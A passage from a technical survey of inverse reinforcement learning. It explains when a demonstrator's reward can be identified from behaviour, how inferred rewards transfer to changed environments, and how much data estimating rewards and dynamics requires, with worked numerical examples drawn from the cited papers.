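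The town with the beach passes the test because home is linked to both of the other places. From home a person can reach the bus or stay at home, and from the bus they can reach the beach or go home. The test fails for someone who picks a café every morning and a restaurant every evening. Their choices show their preferences among cafés and among restaurants, but they never choose between a café and a restaurant. So the observer could add any number c to the reward for every café and subtract c/γ from the reward for every restaurant without changing the predicted behaviour.

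When outcomes are random, the test also requires enough variety in the actions. There is enough variety if each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as it has possible next states. Without enough variety, the test can be misleading. For example, if there is only one action and it can lead to any state, the observer learns nothing about the reward from seeing the demonstrator take it.

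The assumption can also be wrong without the data revealing it. A different demonstrator in the environment with A and B might be indifferent between the two states but get 0.9 from taking a1. They would take a1 71% of the time, like the first demonstrator. An observer who assumes a reward on states will infer that they prefer B by 1. This is the reverse of the anchor error, and the two observers would have identical data.

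The assumption that reward depends only on the state suits the mountain car task, where the goal is to reach a place. Rawat and Rust point out that it rarely holds in economics, where people's rewards usually depend on what they do. For example, a reward based only on a bus's mileage would omit what Harold Zurcher pays to replace its engine.

### A known deadline

The third restriction uses the way behaviour changes as a deadline approaches. On the last step, an agent's choices reflect only immediate rewards, because there are no later ones to consider. One step earlier, they also reflect the reward it expects from the last step. If the reward function stays the same throughout, comparing choices at the two steps separates an action's immediate reward from the value of the state it leads to.

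The two demonstrators in the environment with A and B would be easy to tell apart on their last step. The one who likes being in B would choose between a1 and a2 at random, because they would get no reward from the next state. The one who likes a1 would still take it 71% of the time.

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) worked out when this succeeds for a maximum-entropy demonstrator in a deterministic environment with a single starting state. The 2008 trajectory formula holds in such an environment, so the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities gives the difference between their total rewards. Kim and colleagues call recovering these differences *weak identifiability*. *Strong identifiability* means recovering the reward of every individual state and action, up to a constant. Getting from weak to strong identifiability means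 solving linear equations, like finding the prices of items from the totals on many receipts. This requires trajectories with sufficiently different combinations of states and actions.

Kim and colleagues express this as a condition on a graph. Each point of the graph is a state paired with an action, and an arrow joins two points if the second can directly follow the first. If every point can be reached from every other, the rewards are strongly identifiable over a long enough horizon exactly when the graph is *aperiodic*, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every round trip. In an aperiodic graph there is some number of steps T₀ after which the agent could be at any point, and a horizon of 2T₀ is long enough.

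The person with the cafés and restaurants fails this test too. All their round trips have even length, so every record of a given length from the same start contains the same mix of mornings and evenings. If they could stay in a café through the evening, the mix would vary and the observer could compare the two kinds of meal. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough to make a connected graph aperiodic. Kim and colleagues therefore advise giving mice somewhere to stay still when a neuroscientist wants to infer what they value in a maze of cheese, scents and traps.

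Random outcomes can make it impossible to infer the reward from behaviour. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest, but every action leads to every state with equal probability, so the behaviour provides no information about that reward. Kim and colleagues did not determine when rewards can be identified in random environments. Cao and colleagues answered much of this question by combining conditions like Kim and colleagues' with the earlier requirement that the actions have sufficiently varied outcomes. The heated room meets these conditions because the occupant can leave the temperature as it is and the two actions have different effects in each room.

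All these results require a reward that does not change over time. If it can change from step to step, the observer can choose a different v for every step, and the original ambiguity returns. The observer must also know the deadline and any reward for the final state, and must see many separate runs, because each run has only one last step.

The demonstrator also has to know the deadline, which is doubtful for a mouse. Suppose an experimenter ends each session after a fixed time, and the mouse behaves the same way until the end because it doesn't expect to be removed. The log-policy reward explains this behaviour at every step, with a value function that is zero throughout. If the maze meets Kim and colleagues' conditions, the theorem implies that no other reward does so, up to a constant. The experimenter would then infer a unique reward that only restates what the mouse did.

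### Keeping the whole set

An observer who cannot defend any of these restrictions can work with the whole set of rewards consistent with the behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise most existing methods for picking an arbitrary reward from this set and treating it as the true one. They propose starting from the question the observer wants to answer and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error across the set. That error measures how uninformative the behaviour is for the question.

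For some questions the error is zero. Under every reward that fits the demonstrator's behaviour in A and B, always taking a1 is worth 9 more than always taking a2 from the same start. But when estimating how much the demonstrator likes being in B, only any bounds the observer set on the rewards beforehand limit the error.

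## Using an inferred reward when the environment changes

How much the demonstrator likes being in B starts to matter once the environment changes. Suppose the two actions swap effects, so that a1 now leads to A and a2 leads to B. All three rewards from the earlier table fitted the old behaviour perfectly, but they give different predictions for the new environment.

| Reward | Chance of a1 before the swap | Chance of a1 after the swap |
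|---|---|---|
| True reward: 1 in B, 0 in A | 71% | 29% |
| Log-policy reward (v = 0) | 71% | 71% |
| v = 1 in A, 0 in B | 71% | 94% |

The best action is now a2 under the true reward but still a1 under the log-policy reward. Starting in A, an agent that always takes a1 stays there and earns nothing under the true reward, while one that always takes a2 earns a total of 9.

The rewards come apart because each differs from the true reward f by a shaping term, w(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) w(s'), that contains the old transition model P. If the new transition model is P̃, a reward that fits the old behaviour equals

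f(s,a) + [ w(s) − γ Σ P̃(s'|s,a) w(s') ] + γ Σ [ P̃(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a) ] w(s')

The first bracket is a shaping term for the new environment, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal. The last term is an error that grows with the change in the dynamics. For the log-policy reward, w is the negative of the true value function, and the error adds 0.9 to a1 and subtracts 0.9 from a2. This makes a1 appear 0.9 better than a2 when it is actually 0.9 worse.

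A designer can avoid this problem by adding the shaping bonus to each transition as it happens, so that the bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches. But a reward inferred for states and actions already averages any such bonus over the old environment's transitions.

### Watching the same demonstrator in two environments

If the observer can also watch the demonstrator after the swap, the ambiguity disappears. Cao and colleagues' second theorem generalizes this to two soft-optimal demonstrators, or one observed twice, with the same reward but different transition models or discount factors. If the two environments differ in the right way, at most one reward, up to a constant, explains both policies.

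The proof applies the formula for all consistent rewards to each environment. With a tilde marking everything that belongs to the second one, the two expressions for the reward must be equal, so

λ log [ π(a|s) / π̃(a|s) ] = γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') − γ̃ Σ P̃(s'|s,a) ṽ(s') − v(s) + ṽ(s)

(The paper mistakenly prints v instead of ṽ in the second sum.) The observer knows the left-hand side from the two policies. The unknowns are the 2n values of the two value functions, and there is one linear equation for each state-action pair. Given v, the observer can compute the reward.

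The equations determine v up to a constant if the pair of environments is *value-distinguishing*. This means that whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

w(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) w(s') = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s'|s,a) w̃(s') for every state and action,

at least one of them is constant. In other words, apart from constants, no change to the reward counts as shaping in both environments.

The swapped pair passes. Let D be w(B) − w(A), and let D̃ be the same difference for w̃. Subtracting the equation for a1 in A from the equation for a1 in B gives D = D̃, because a1 leads to the same place from both states. Subtracting the equation for a2 in A from the equation for a1 in A gives D = −D̃, because the swap reversed the actions. Together, these equations make D and D̃ both zero.

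With the actual data, the same two subtractions recover the reward. A demonstrator who likes B takes a1 71% of the time before the swap and 29% afterwards. The value differences are then equal and add up to 2, so B is worth 1 more than A. A demonstrator who enjoys a1 itself takes it 71% of the time in both environments. The differences then add up to 0, and the observer correctly concludes that this demonstrator is indifferent between A and B.

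The theorem assumes that the reward stays the same, and a violation will not always be visible in the data. Suppose the observer watches one person before the swap, who likes B, and a different person after it, who enjoys a1. Both take a1 71% of the time. The log-policy reward fits both records perfectly, although it is wrong about the first person.

Changing only the discount factor can also make the two people behave differently. With γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, the person who likes B takes a1 only 62% of the time, because arriving in B is a future benefit and now counts for less. The person who enjoys a1 still takes it 71% of the time. An experimenter can't easily make someone less patient, but giving each session a fixed probability of ending at every step has the same effect, provided the demonstrator knows about it.

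Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly when observing behaviour under two discount factors is enough to identify the reward. The condition is the same one that makes a reward on states identifiable from a single environment. The example of the person with the cafés and restaurants doesn't meet it, so their reward can't be identified this way, whatever the two discount factors are. For linear systems with quadratic rewards, the kind Kalman studied, Cao and colleagues show that varying the discount factor is always enough to identify the reward.

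### A rank test

It is hard to check directly that no pair of non-constant functions satisfies a set of equations, so Rolland and colleagues replace the definition with an equivalent test that a computer can run. They write the coefficients of the two value functions side by side, with one row for each state and action. For the swapped pair with γ = 0.9, this gives the following matrix.

| State and action | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
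|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B, a1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 1 |
| A, a2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B, a2 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of linearly independent columns. Here the first two columns have the same sum as the last two, which reflects the constant that cannot be determined. The columns have no other linear dependence, so the rank is 3, as required.

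Rolland and colleagues ran the test on 100 pairs of randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed. Two versions of a 100-square grid also passed. They differed only in how often a move did not go as intended, which was 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other.

In many realistic environments, however, no number of demonstrators can identify the full reward, because the state includes an *exogenous* variable. This is a part of the state, such as the weather, that changes regardless of the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Someone may love sunny days, but they cannot bring one about, so a reward for sunshine would not change what they do in any environment where their actions don't affect the weather.

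This failure doesn't always matter for transfer. A program that plans for the same person in a new environment can't change the weather either, so it doesn't need to know how much they like sunshine. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer. Observing demonstrators in two environments is enough to plan optimally in a third if and only if also observing one in the third would narrow down the reward no further. In a grid with a random wind, observing four demonstrators who faced different wind patterns was enough to plan for any other pattern, although the reward remained unidentified.

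They found the same in a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states, the test required a rank of 799, and two environments with different amounts of fluctuation gave a rank of only 552. The inferred reward still led to the right decisions in a third environment with far larger fluctuations. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, they could identify it exactly from the data.

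### When two environments are different, but only just

The rank test assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the test can badly mislead an observer who has a finite number of recordings.

Their example again has two states, A and B, with a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. In one environment, every action leads to A with probability 0.75. In the other, every action leads to A with probability 0.25, except that taking a2 in A raises this probability by a small amount β. The demonstrators have almost no influence over where they go, so their behaviour is almost no evidence of what they like. Yet the pair of environments passes the rank test for any β above zero.

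Suppose the observer gets the sign wrong and infers a reward of −1 in B. Both demonstrators are still almost exactly optimal under that reward, and a finite sample may not reveal the difference. The observer then uses this reward in a new environment, where a2 keeps an agent in A and every other action moves it to B permanently. (The paper's definition has a2 work in the other state, but its figures fit this version.) An agent planning with the wrong reward stays in A with probability 0.96 at each step. Averaged over the two starting states, its total falls 4.81 short of the best possible, which is about 16, counting the bonus for randomness.

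A useful measure must reflect how much the environments differ. In each environment, the reward changes that don't affect behaviour form a subspace with one dimension per state. Observing behaviour in two environments leaves the reward undetermined up to changes that lie in both subspaces. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the *principal angles* between the subspaces, which extend the angle between two lines to higher dimensions. The smallest angle is always zero, because const ​reward changes lie in both subspaces. The second smallest measures how close the subspaces are to sharing another direction. It is 84 degrees for the swapped pair, close to the maximum of 90, and in the example above it shrinks towards zero as β does.

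If both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

C × ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

where θ is the second angle and C depends on the problem. Halving a small angle therefore quadruples the bound. The rank test asks only whether θ is above zero.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested how the angle affects transfer in a grid where one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the inferred reward then transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions swapped.

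The bound is much less useful for deciding how many recordings to collect. With γ = 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a temperature of 1, C contains a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. C also grows as the demonstrator makes fewer mistakes.

### Choosing the environments

An experimenter who can choose the environments in which to watch the demonstrator should be able to learn more about the reward than one who has to accept whichever two are available. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Amin and Singh, covers the extreme case, in which the experimenter can set every transition probability. Their demonstrator is strictly optimal and its reward depends only on the state, so the experimenter can recover the reward only up to an added constant and a change of scale.

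The procedure has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the demonstrator choose, in each pair, between staying put and moving to the other state for good. The preferred states go on to another round, as in a knockout tournament, until one remains. A similar tournament finds the least preferred state.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the demonstrator gambles, raise α, and if not, lower it. Halving the range of possible values each time homes in on the point of indifference, which gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

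Because one experiment can test all the states at once, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

Few experimenters can change an environment that freely. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze but can't make a mouse jump from one corner to another. When the choice of environments is limited in this way, Amin and Singh choose each one greedily, picking the one whose result is guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards. They prove that this needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best strategy. They also show that using a single environment can leave large errors. In 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10 and five worth 1, even the best of many single-maze set-ups misjudged some square's reward by more than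 5.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to soft-optimal demonstrators and finite recordings. The learner has a fixed list of environments and asks for demonstrations in one at a time. An environment is informative about some aspect of the reward if a small change in that aspect would noticeably alter the demonstrator's behaviour there.

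In the warm-up phase, the algorithm goes through the list of environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. In the active phase, it uses the estimate to calculate which environment would add the most information, asks for a demonstration there and updates the estimate. Both phases use the transition model of every environment on the list.

The loss in the worst environment on the list falls roughly as 1/n after n rounds, so doubling the number of demonstrations about halves the loss. After the warm-up, this rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. An environment that isn't on the list may add an error that more demonstrations can't remove, because it can depend on aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals.

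In one test, Villin and colleagues generated lists of ten environments with 20 states each, collected 100 demonstrations, and measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments. In some lists the environments all differed from one another about equally, and in others the differences were uneven. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
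|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in a single environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in a single environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments helped most when the differences between them were uneven, and gave no advantage when all the environments on a list revealed the same information. The last two rows weaken the usual argument for IRL, because a reward inferred in one environment transferred worse than a copy of the behaviour.

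The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a set of 100 random mazes, where active choice needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 taken from the mazes in turn. But this result came from the version without a warm-up, which the theory does not cover. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The active rule often selected mazes with no route to any goal. A soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that the reachable squares are all equally good.

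The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows the demonstrator's temperature. A wrong temperature adds an error that more data will not remove. Villin and colleagues tested only small environments where they could compute everything exactly, and their simulated demonstrators fitted the assumptions.

### Transfer from a single environment

Often there is only one environment to learn from. Without restrictions on the reward, it then cannot transfer exactly even to slightly different dynamics, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss is small if the new environment is close enough to the old one. Here they measure closeness by the largest principal angle between the two environments' dynamics, which has to be small. More recordings reduce the part of the bound due to estimation, but not the part due to the change of environment.

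For larger changes, Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case approach applies directly to planning in the new environment. Suppose the observer of A and B saw only the behaviour before the swap, and knows that being in B is worth between 0 and 1 more than being in A. The right action after the swap is a2 at one end of this range and a1 at the other. Committing to either action risks a loss of 9. Tossing a coin at every step to choose between them limits the loss to 4.5, and no other policy has a better guarantee. An observer who finds a loss of 4.5 unacceptable needs more information before acting.

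The usual alternative is to pick one reward by assumption, such as by fixing the reward of an anchor action. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) ask how best to transfer such a reward when the observer has to estimate both environments from recorded transitions. The obvious method, inferring the reward in the old environment and then planning with it in the new one, treats any error from the first step as part of the reward in the second.

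The method solves the Bellman equations of both environments together, as a minimax problem. One set of functions represents the candidate values, and an opposing set is used to find where those values violate the equations. Near the solution, small errors in solving the old environment's equation no longer affect the new values directly, but errors in its estimated transition model still do.

Hao and colleagues tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, using no treatment as the anchor. With 2,500 recorded episodes from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the states' values from 83.4 to 6.7. But the resulting treatment policy hardly improved, as its shortfall from the best policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The joint method might therefore help doctors much more with predicting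 how well a patient will do than with deciding what to prescribe.

With unlimited data the two methods give the same answer, so neither can correct a bad anchor. The observer who wrongly assumed that a2 brings no reward in A or B would recommend a1 after the swap with either method.

### When the learner does not know the demonstrator's dynamics

So far the observer has known, or been able to estimate, how the environment worked during the demonstrations. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a learner that has only its own transition model and a record of how often the demonstrator visited each state. For example, a self-driving car might learn from recordings of a car with different brakes. Adversarial IRL, by contrast, learns the reward in the demonstrator's environment and applies it under new dynamics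 only afterwards.

The learner applies maximum causal entropy IRL as if the recordings came from its own environment. Viano and colleagues compare the result with what the learner would have achieved from demonstrations in its own environment, and show that the loss is at most

γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. To find d, they add up the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for the next state, and take the largest such sum over all states and actions. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the bound is 90d. No two policies can differ by more than 20 in that case, so the bound is uninformative once d exceeds 0.22.

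The loss comes from treating the demonstrator's accidental failures as choices. In a small example, an agent chooses once between two actions and then stays for good in a state worth 1 or a state worth −1. The demonstrator always takes the better action, but in their environment that action fails 10% of the time and leads to the bad state. In the learner's environment it never fails, so the learner has to choose the bad state deliberately 10% of the time to match the recorded frequencies.

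With γ = 0.9, the loss from this mistake is 1.8 out of a possible 9. Viano and colleagues' bound allows a loss of 18 here, although they call it tight. The example confirms that the loss can grow in proportion to d, but it doesn't confirm the bound's dependence on the discount factor.

To fix this, they train the learner against an imaginary opponent who takes control with a fixed probability at each step and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent takes control 10% of the time in the example, it accounts for all the visits to the bad state. The learner can then match the record while always choosing the good action, and the loss disappears.

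This works so well because the opponent imitates exactly the kind of bad luck the demonstrator had. In general, the robust method has a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one. In grid worlds, it did better than ordinary IRL when the demonstrator's environment was much noisier than the learner's, and sometimes slightly worse when there was little noise. Those results were obtained with the best of four settings for the opponent's strength. Someone who didn't know the true reward would have to choose the setting another way, and Viano and colleagues suggest basing it on a rough estimate of the demonstrator's transition model.

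## Estimating the transition model from data

The simplest way to estimate a transition model is to count. If the recordings contain n(s,a) occasions on which the demonstrator took action a in state s, and n(s,a,s') of these led to state s', the estimate is

P̂(s'|s,a) = n(s,a,s') / n(s,a)

Economists often start by estimating the transition probabilities from data. Rawat and Rust describe two-step methods that do this and then treat the estimates as known while estimating the reward. These methods assume that the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics are correct.

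### Good demonstrators leave gaps

Suppose an observer records the heated room for 200 hours, and the occupant makes the choice that favours warmth nine times in ten. A typical record would look like this.

| Room now | Action | Times taken | Warm an hour later | Estimated chance of warmth | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Press | 18 | 14 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Cold | Wait | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
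| Warm | Press | 18 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Warm | Wait | 162 | 162 | 1 | 1 |

The estimate for waiting in a cold room happens to be exactly right, but it is based on only two observations. If waiting warmed the room half the time, the room would still have stayed cold both times with probability one quarter.

A more reliable occupant provides even less information. Someone who errs one time in a hundred seldom lets the room get cold, and almost never waits when the room is cold. The observer would see them wait in a cold room about once in 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a general problem. Demonstrations show desired behaviour in desired states, so they often cannot support an accurate transition model, yet the inference has to compare the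 demonstrator's actions with the alternatives.

When an action never occurs in the data, the formula divides zero by zero, so the observer has to use a default estimate instead. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make every next state equally likely. This does no harm in their setting, because their algorithm later tries every action in every state. When the observer has only demonstrations, the default can determine the conclusion. In the earlier example, the demonstrator always takes a1, which leads to B with probability p = 0.7, and the probability q that a2 leads to B is unknown. The default sets q to 0.5, so the observer concludes that the demonstrator prefers B, which is wrong if q is really 0.8.

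An observer who can try a2 will eventually find out, but more similar actions take more trials to tell apart. If q is 0.8, about 64 trials put the expected estimate two standard errors above 0.7. If q is 0.71, it takes more than 8,000.

### Fitting the reward and the dynamics together

Counting uses only what happened after each action. Herman and colleagues also use the choice of action as evidence about the dynamics. They look for the reward and transition model that together make the whole record most probable, by maximising

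Σ [ log π(a_t|s_t) + log P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) ]

over all the recorded steps. Counting maximises the second term alone. The first term also depends on the dynamics, because a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses actions according to where they expect them to lead.

In the heated room, this can make up for the shortage of data on waiting in the cold. Suppose the observer knows the other three probabilities of warmth and assumes that the reward depends only on temperature. In a warm room, the occupant waits nine times as often as they press, which gives the difference in value of 3.66 found earlier. In a cold room, they press nine times as often as they wait. Given the same difference in value, the probability of warmth must be 0.75 higher after pressing than after waiting. It is 0.75 after pressing, so waiting must always leave the room cold.

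If waiting warmed the room half the time, the occupant would press in only about 68% of cold hours. They would press 18 or more times in about one in fifty records of 20 cold hours. So the occupant's choices are stronger evidence about the effect of waiting than the outcomes of the two times they waited.

This inference fails if the reward can depend freely on the action, because a reward equal to the log of the policy then fits the choices under any dynamics. Herman and colleagues avoid the problem by writing the reward as a weighted sum of a few features and by using the same transition parameters in many states.

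They search for the parameters by following the gradient. For any parameter, with ∂ marking the derivative,

∂ log π(a|s) = ∂Q(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) ∂Q(s,b)

An adjustment therefore makes an action more likely only if it raises that action's value by more than the average for the state. The derivative of the action value is

∂Q(s,a) = ∂r(s,a) + γ Σ ∂P(s'|s,a) V(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Σ_a' π(a'|s') ∂Q(s',a')

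The first term is the direct effect of a reward weight. The second is the effect of a transition parameter, because making a valuable next state more likely raises the value of the action. The third carries both effects back from later states. Like the Bellman equation, this equation has a single solution, and repeated substitution converges to it.

The algorithm starts from transition counts and a guess at the reward. In each round it solves the soft Bellman equations, computes the policy and the gradient, and adjusts all the parameters. Each round therefore still requires solving a planning problem, and the gradient adds a further calculation for each parameter.

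Fitting the reward function and transition model together was unusual in IRL but familiar in economics. Rawat and Rust write the full likelihood for economic models as the same product of choice and transition probabilities, and they give a 1988 algorithm for maximising it.

Herman and colleagues tested the method on a grid made from a satellite image of forest and open terrain. An agent could stay put or try to move north, east, south or west. On open terrain, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and went to the left or right with probability 0.1 each. In the forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3, and otherwise the agent ended up at random in one of the other squares it could have reached, including its current one. The agent therefore had to weigh shortcuts through the forest against longer but more reliable routes. The reward was highest at the goal and also favoured roads, which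 are bright in the image.

The observer had to estimate two reward weights and nine sets of transition probabilities, one for each direction on each terrain and one for staying put. Each set covered five outcomes, giving 45 transition parameters. The two comparison methods were maximum causal entropy IRL, with transition probabilities estimated from counts and smoothed towards equal values, and relative entropy IRL, which estimates the reward from sampled trajectories.

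The joint method recovered the transition model and the policy more accurately than either alternative, and it needed far fewer demonstrations to predict new ones well. Its advantage in prediction was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations. Herman and colleagues then applied the estimated reward and dynamics to a second satellite image. The joint method again predicted behaviour best, and its advantage was significant with more than twelve demonstrations.

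These conditions were favourable because the simulated demonstrator was exactly soft-optimal and the observer knew the right features and which squares were forest. The method allows the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics to be wrong, but the experiment assumed they were correct. If a real walker underestimated the difficulty of the forest, this assumption would pull the estimated dynamics towards the walker's mistake.

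### How errors in the dynamics affect the reward

A separate line of research asks how much an error in the transition model matters, whichever reward the observer eventually picks. It studies the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, write these rewards as

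r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') − ζ(s,a)

Here V can be any function of the state. The number ζ(s,a) is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others, because we can't tell from the behaviour how much worse those are. This formula assumes a demonstrator who never errs. Cao and colleagues give the corresponding formula for soft-optimal behaviour.

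The formula makes it easy to trace an error. Take any reward in the true set and replace P with the estimate P̂, keeping V and ζ the same. The result belongs to the estimated set, and it differs from the original reward by at most

γ | Σ [ P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a) ] V(s') |

If the observer is wrong about which actions the demonstrator ever takes, that adds another error. In the 200-hour record, the estimated chance that pressing warms a cold room is 0.03 too high. With a warm room valued at 5 and a cold one at 3.75, the corresponding reward is wrong by only about 0.03.

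This bound guarantees that the estimated set contains a reward close to the demonstrator's, but the set may also contain very different rewards, and the observer could pick one of those.

The guarantee can also fail when the observer restricts the allowed rewards to narrow the set. In an example from the 2023 paper by Metelli and colleagues, the reward depends only on the state. The demonstrator takes an action that leads to one state with probability ½ + ε/4 and otherwise to another, rather than an alternative that leads to each with probability ½. If the observer estimates the first probability as ½ − ε/4, they infer the opposite preference between the states. (The paper prints the resulting inequality the wrong way round.) Suppose the demonstrator's true rewards for the two states are 1 and −1. The nearest pair in the estimated set is 0 and 0, so the error is 1 however small ε is.

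If the reward could depend on the action, a small bonus for the demonstrator's choice would compensate for the error in the dynamics, but a reward that depends only on the state can't include that bonus. Metelli and colleagues find a similar jump when they require the reward to stay the same over time. Both restrictions can help an observer identify a reward from exact data, but they can also make the inference much more sensitive to a wrong transition model. The danger is greatest when the demonstrator's action and an alternative have nearly the same effects. If their chances of reaching the preferred state differ by 0.5, an error of 0.01 cannot reverse the conclusion.

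### How many samples are enough

The 2021 paper by Metelli and colleagues gave what they believed was the first bound on the number of samples IRL needs when the dynamics are unknown. They assume that the observer can choose any state and action, see a next state drawn from the true dynamics, and ask what the demonstrator would do. Sampling every state and action equally often, the observer needs a number of samples that grows no faster than

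S A / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² )

apart from logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the permitted error in the action values. This form assumes rewards of at most 1 and the same discount factor in the environment where the observer will use the reward. Halving the permitted error quadruples the bound, while raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 10,000. For ordinary reinforcement learning with the same access, the exponent is 3 instead of 4.

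The bound covers transfer to a new environment with known dynamics, but it assumes that every reward in the original feasible set also explains how the demonstrator would behave there. The environment with the swapped actions violates this assumption, because a reward for taking a1 explains the demonstrator's behaviour in the original environment but not in the new one.

In 2023 Metelli and colleagues showed that no algorithm can avoid a heavy demand for data. They consider tasks with a fixed number of steps H and rewards between −1 and 1, and require every reward in the true set to have a counterpart within ε in the estimated set, and vice versa. To achieve this with probability at least 1 − δ, any algorithm needs a number of samples that, in the hardest problems, grows at least as fast as

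H³ S A × (S + log(1/δ)) / ε²

If the dynamics are the same at every step, H² replaces H³ in the bound. The bound applies even when the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, so all of these samples are used to learn the dynamics.

One part of the proof uses a problem in which the demonstrator's action and all but one of the alternatives lead to a good state or a bad one with equal probability. The remaining alternative makes the good state slightly more likely. The observer has to find this alternative, because a reward is feasible only if it gives the demonstrator some reason not to take that action.

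Uniform sampling matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but the constants leave a large gap. With 10 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, unchanging dynamics, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound is about 14,600 samples, while the upper bound for uniform sampling is about 2.2 billion. The results are much more useful for understanding how the difficulty grows than for planning an experiment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that adding less skilled demonstrators makes the problem require more data than it does with a single optimal demonstrator.

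### Exploring the environment

Few observers can sample the outcome of any action in any state on request. A robot in a building, for example, has to travel to a room before it can learn what its actions do there. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) study an observer who can act in the environment from a fixed starting state and ask for the demonstrator's advice along the way, in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

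In one example, a person recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The person may prefer the treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. To interpret the advice, the observer has to learn what both paths are like.

The AceIRL algorithm calculates how uncertain the reward is for each state and action. This uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits. A simple version of the algorithm uses the uncertainty as the reward in a planning problem, so the best plan leads to the places where the observer knows least. The full version chooses the plan that should leave the least uncertainty, and considers only policies that could still be optimal.

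In the worst case, the number of samples grows no faster than H⁵SA/ε², the same as Lindner and colleagues' bound for uniform sampling with free choice of state and action. The experimental results are less encouraging. The table gives the average number of samples needed to find a policy whose shortfall was less than 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies.

| Environment | Random exploration | AceIRL, simple | AceIRL, full | Uniform sampling with free choice |
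|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 | 1,900 |
| Double chain | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 | 1,980 |
| Chain | 161 | 153 | 142 | 78 |
| Grid | 45 | 46 | 48 | 43 |

In the first two environments, the full algorithm needed far fewer samples than random exploration but more than five times as many as an observer with free choice. The simple version did worse than random exploration in the environment with four paths. In the grid, the method of exploration made little difference. The full algorithm did worse when it updated its plan less often. With 200 episodes between updates instead of 50, it needed 16,160 samples in the environment with four paths.

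### Learning from recordings alone

A biologist with only an archive of recordings cannot explore to collect more data. For this setting, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, take any choice of V and ζ and compute the reward from the feasible-set formula, using transition probabilities estimated from counts. To account for gaps in the data, they then subtract a penalty that is larger for actions the recordings show less often. The penalty is large enough that, with high probability, the estimated reward is never higher than the one the true dynamics would give.

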